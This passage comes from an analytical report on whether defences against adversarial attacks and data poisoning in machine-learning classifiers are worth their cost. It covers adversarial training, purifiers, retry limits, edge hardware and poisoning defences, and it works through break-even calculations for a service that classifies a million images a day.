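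Google had published the model, so this was a white-box attack, a kind that Raff and colleagues rate as impractical for most attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) agrees that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems. But attackers can train a substitute model on similar data, craft an attack against it, and use that attack on the real model. This requires neither the real model's parameters nor any test queries.

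Raff and colleagues suggest retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. In the Gmail tests, retraining from a different random start helped, but attacks that changed ten bytes still worked 35% of the time. Attackers who trained several substitute models did much better.

The repair to the file-type model, however, supports considering defences other than adversarial training. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Nasr and colleagues instead scrambled each input with a secret key before a private version of the model read it. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. An attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now uses this defence. It depends on keeping the key secret, and its inventors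 doubt that it would suit harder tasks, where scrambling might destroy the patterns the model needs.

Raff and colleagues also overstate the computation needed for robust training, putting it at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at nine times for a ten-step attack. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 measured 19.25 seconds per epoch with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack, or 6.4 times as long.

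The assumption that all errors cost the same matters even more. If a successful attack costs $c_a$ and an ordinary error costs $c_n$, the condition becomes

$$z < \frac{A\,p\,c_a}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

If an attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, losing 7.9 points of accuracy to a defence is justified once about one query in 11,000 is an attack, compared with one in 12 if the two cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their advice to most companies therefore depends on attacks being rare, and they estimated how often attacks occur by judgement. Few attacks are known, which is some evidence that they are rare, but a successful attack can easily go unnoticed.

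### The decision rule

A defence is worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents, after allowing for the clean accuracy it gives up. Over a year, the condition is

$$F + dD + qQ \;<\; (a_0 s_0 - a_1 s_1)\,H \;-\; v\Delta Q$$

The left side is what the buyer spends on engineering, datasets and queries. On the right, $a$ is the expected number of attacks, $s$ is the share that succeed, and $H$ is the average loss from a successful attack. The subscript 0 means without the defence and 1 means with it. The last term is the cost of lost clean accuracy. The earlier formula included this in the total cost, but here the left side excludes it to avoid counting it twice.

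**The number of attacks** is usually the least certain term. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives an upper bound. If reviewers check $n$ predictions and find no attack, the share of predictions that are attacks is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For a thousand checks, that limit is 0.3%, so a service with a million queries a day could still receive up to 3,000 attacks daily.

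A defence can also reduce the number of attacks by making them unprofitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, trained a detector of Twitter spam using estimates of what each change costs a spammer, since buying a new domain name, for example, is cheaper than renting new servers. The best version made evasion 10.6 times as expensive. An attack that had cost 10 cents would then cost $1.06, which would stop a spammer who earns 50 cents from it but not one who earns $5.

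*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) treats evasion as a search for the cheapest set of changes a phisher can make to a website to avoid detection. Even if a defence blocks many other options, it does not raise the attacker's minimum cost unless it also blocks the cheapest one.

**The share of attacks that succeed** comes from robust accuracy under the strongest attack so far, adjusted for the number of tries. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because later attacks tend to be better. A buyer also needs to estimate what share of real attackers would stay within the perturbation budget, since the published figure doesn't cover attacks that exceed it.

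**The loss from a successful attack** may vary enormously, and an average hides this. A company that could not survive the worst case may reasonably pay more for defences than the rule allows, as people do for insurance.

The loss of accuracy is much easier to estimate, because the buyer can run the defended and undefended models on their own data and count the additional mistakes.

The benefit is therefore far less certain than the cost. If the estimated number of attacks could be wrong by a factor of ten and the estimated average loss by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 30. It is often more useful to calculate how many attacks would justify the defence, then judge whether that many are likely.

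### A million images a day

Suppose a service classifies a million photographs a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. The table takes its processing times per ImageNet image from Nguyen and colleagues for the diffusion purifiers and from Räber and colleagues for the codec CRDR. An H100 rents for $3 an hour and an RTX 3090 for 20 cents.

| Defence | Chips needed | Computing per day | Computing per year |
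|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR | 0.17 RTX 3090s | $0.83 | $300 |
| NADD | 12.5 H100s | $900 | $329,000 |
| DiffPure | 48 H100s | $3,440 | $1.26 million |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 544 H100s | $39,200 | $14.3 million |

A real service would need more chips at busy times, but processing images in batches would reduce the number. If the H100 gained as much from batches of eight as an A100 did in Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure would need about 21 chips instead of 48, which would still cost about $1,500 a day.

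A one-off training run is much cheaper than DiffPure at this volume. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial training on ImageNet for CLIP, a public model that links pictures and text. The smaller version took about 10 hours on one A100, or $30 at $3 an hour. The larger took six days on four A100s, or about $1,700. The method also needs a caption for each training image, and another model took ten days on two A100s to write them, which adds $1,440. The larger run and its captions together would cost less than one day of DiffPure.

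These figures come from different hardware, and CLIP is not the classifier used in the purifier tests, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. The record CIFAR-10 model's cost of about $7,000 is a poor guide to this service's costs, because CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many pixels as the service's images.

A buyer may be able to use a public robust model instead of training one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests public models from RobustBench on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. One, a ConvNeXt-S, had 75.0% clean accuracy and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. It needs roughly twice the arithmetic of a ResNet-50, so running it on an RTX 3090 would cost about 30 cents a day more. A service with its own categories would have to adapt the model and retest it.

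By comparison, NADD with a ResNet-50 is 1.2 points more accurate on clean images. If each error costs one cent, the improvement is worth about $120 a day, but running NADD costs $900. NADD is also nine points less robust.

At this volume, each percentage point of clean accuracy is worth $100 a day. A Swin-B from the same tests had 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack. Choosing it over the ConvNeXt-S would save about $410 a day in errors but lose half a point of robust accuracy, a difference too small to measure on 1,000 images. CRDR's low price in the table doesn't include the cost of its extra errors, about $1,900 a day.

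### How many attacks would justify a defence

Suppose the same service loses $20 each time an attacker gets a banned image accepted. The figures in this example are invented, except for the purifier's speed, which is NADD's.

- With no defence, every attack succeeds.
- A robust model costs $2,000 a year to train and loses 2 points of clean accuracy, worth $73,000 a year. Attacks succeed 45% of the time.
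- A purifier costs $328,500 a year to run and loses 1 point of clean accuracy, worth $36,500. Attacks succeed 35% of the time.

The robust model costs $75,000 a year in total and prevents an average loss of $11 per attack, so it breaks even at about 6,800 attacks a year, or 19 a day. The purifier costs $365,000 a year and prevents an average loss of $13 per attack, so compared with no defence it breaks even at about 77 attacks a day.

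The purifier should be compared with the robust model, because the buyer could have that instead. The purifier costs $290,000 more and prevents only $2 more in losses per attack, so it is worth the difference only above about 400 attacks a day. Between 77 and 400 attacks a day, a buyer who compared the purifier with having no defence would approve it and be worse off than with the robust model.

The table shows the yearly gain over having no defence:

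| Attacks per day | Robust model | Purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$35,000 | −$318,000 |
| 100 | $327,000 | $110,000 |
| 1,000 | $3.94 million | $4.38 million |

Each tenfold change in the attack rate changes the best choice. At ten attacks a day, the best choice is to use neither defence, though the service still loses $73,000 a year. A sign-up requirement, the kind of measure Raff and colleagues recommend, would be worth up to $36,500 a year if it halved the number of attacks.

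An audit can help a buyer decide which row applies. Ruling out a rate of 1,000 attacks a day takes about 3,000 checks in which reviewers find none, and ruling out 100 a day takes about 30,000. At ten cents per check, the audits cost $300 and $3,000, far less than choosing the wrong defence. But reviewers must be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, which is difficult when the changes are invisible.

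This example also assumes a generous advantage for the purifier, since adversarially trained models have higher robust accuracy in published tests on ImageNet. If attacks on the purifier succeeded 40% of the time instead of 35%, the buyer would have to face about 800 attacks a day for the purifier to justify its extra cost. At 45%, its only advantage would be one percentage point of clean accuracy, which is worth much less than the cost of the computing.

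### Attackers who don't know about the defence

JPEG compression works well against attackers who don't expect it, but hardly helps against those who do. In tests by Räber and colleagues, it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points, which would cost the million-image service $1,000 a day. It therefore makes sense mainly for a buyer who can't replace the classifier and whose attackers have little to gain. Even then, it stops being worthwhile once one attacker works out that the service uses it and shares the method.

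An adversarially trained model is the best-supported defence for images against adaptive attackers. It costs little per query, and its measured robustness has held up better than that of purifiers or codecs. The hybrid version of TARO could change this recommendation if independent researchers confirm its results and the buyer can afford the computing. A certified defence is preferable only when the buyer needs a proof of robustness and the guaranteed radius covers the changes that matter.

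### Limited and unlimited retries

Locking an account after a few failures makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the model's answers. In the phishing study, an attacker with few queries may miss the easiest way past the detector. Limiting attempts also makes a random purifier less risky, because the attacker has fewer chances of getting a random draw that lets the attack through.

*Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) assumes unlimited queries because a limit would also restrict ordinary use. A server also can't count how often someone tests a model on their own machine, which is where Google's phishing filter sends its updated weights. A limit does nothing against attackers who prepare everything on a substitute model.

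If attackers can retry without limit, the evidence favours an adversarially trained model that gives the same answer every time. An attacker can still search for a better image but gains nothing by resubmitting the same one. If the service can strictly limit retries, a purifier loses less of its protection, but the operator would still have to judge whether that protection is worth the running cost.

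### Tight deadlines

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, and NADD takes about 30 times that long. Adversarial training is the obvious choice in this case because it adds no computation to a query.

CRDR might also be fast enough. It averaged 15 milliseconds per image over 100 images on an RTX 3090, but a single image could take longer if the test processed images in batches. The purifier PureVQ-GAN could be an alternative, but someone would first need to time it on the buyer's hardware and test it properly against attacks.

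### Battery-powered devices

An H100 at its full 700 watts would use about 0.2 watt-hours to purify one image with NADD. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so it could power the purification of only about 70 images even if the phone ran the purifier as efficiently. An adversarially trained model takes no more energy to run than an ordinary model of the same size, so the best choice is usually the smallest one that is robust enough.

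Special hardware can change the comparison. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested defences on a neuromorphic chip, which uses most of its energy when its artificial neurons send signals. The task was to detect faults from a simulated lunar rover's sensor data.

| Configuration | Energy per input | PGD success | Timing attack success |
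|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 µJ | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Input encoding | 51.4 µJ | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Adding adjustable firing thresholds | 49.8 µJ | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| Adding limits on unstable learning | 45.1 µJ | 18.7% | 25.1% |

The first layer uses extra energy because it represents each input as several possible signal patterns. The last layer stops connections from learning when their updates vary too much, which reduces activity across the network. The network therefore uses 6% less energy with the complete defence than without it, but it takes 1.2 milliseconds per input instead of 1.1.

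Kaczmarek says the saving would probably not carry over to an ordinary processor, which does the same arithmetic however active the network is. The robustness result also needs a stronger test. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 within a perturbation limit of 0.1, so an input value that started unchanged could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Someone who already uses this kind of chip has good reason to try the defence, but the results don't justify buying the chip for security alone.

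### One dataset used by many models

When several models learn from the same data, cleaning it once spreads the cost over all of them. For small, invisible changes to 1% of the images, the evidence supports PureGen's energy-based purifier, or JPEG compression if tests on the buyer's own data show it works. At a 10% poison rate, PureGen's diffusion version gives better protection. None of these methods corrects false labels.

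Raff and colleagues also suggest attaching a digital signature to each image and its label, so that any later change to either makes the signature invalid. This takes almost no computation. The method can't detect an image poisoned before the company collected it, so it is better suited to data the company gathers and labels itself than to pictures from the web.

Partition aggregation, which trains many models on separate slices of the data, offers a guarantee but adds to the cost of every model built this way. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured its energy use on CIFAR-10 in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. Using 500 slices instead of 15 took just over 200 watt-hours more, or about 3 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%. If each error costs one cent, the additional errors cost about $3,000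 per million queries.

With 15 slices, the attack caused fewer than 1% of the intended errors at poison rates up to 15%, but 28% at a rate of 40%. A guarantee from 15 models can cover at most seven added or removed images. The attacker altered far more than that, so most of this protection was unproven. Losada and colleagues found that the poison rate had no clear effect on energy use. Because the defender uses the extra energy whether or not anyone has attacked the data, the method is hard to justify unless poisoning is likely or the buyer needs the guarantee.
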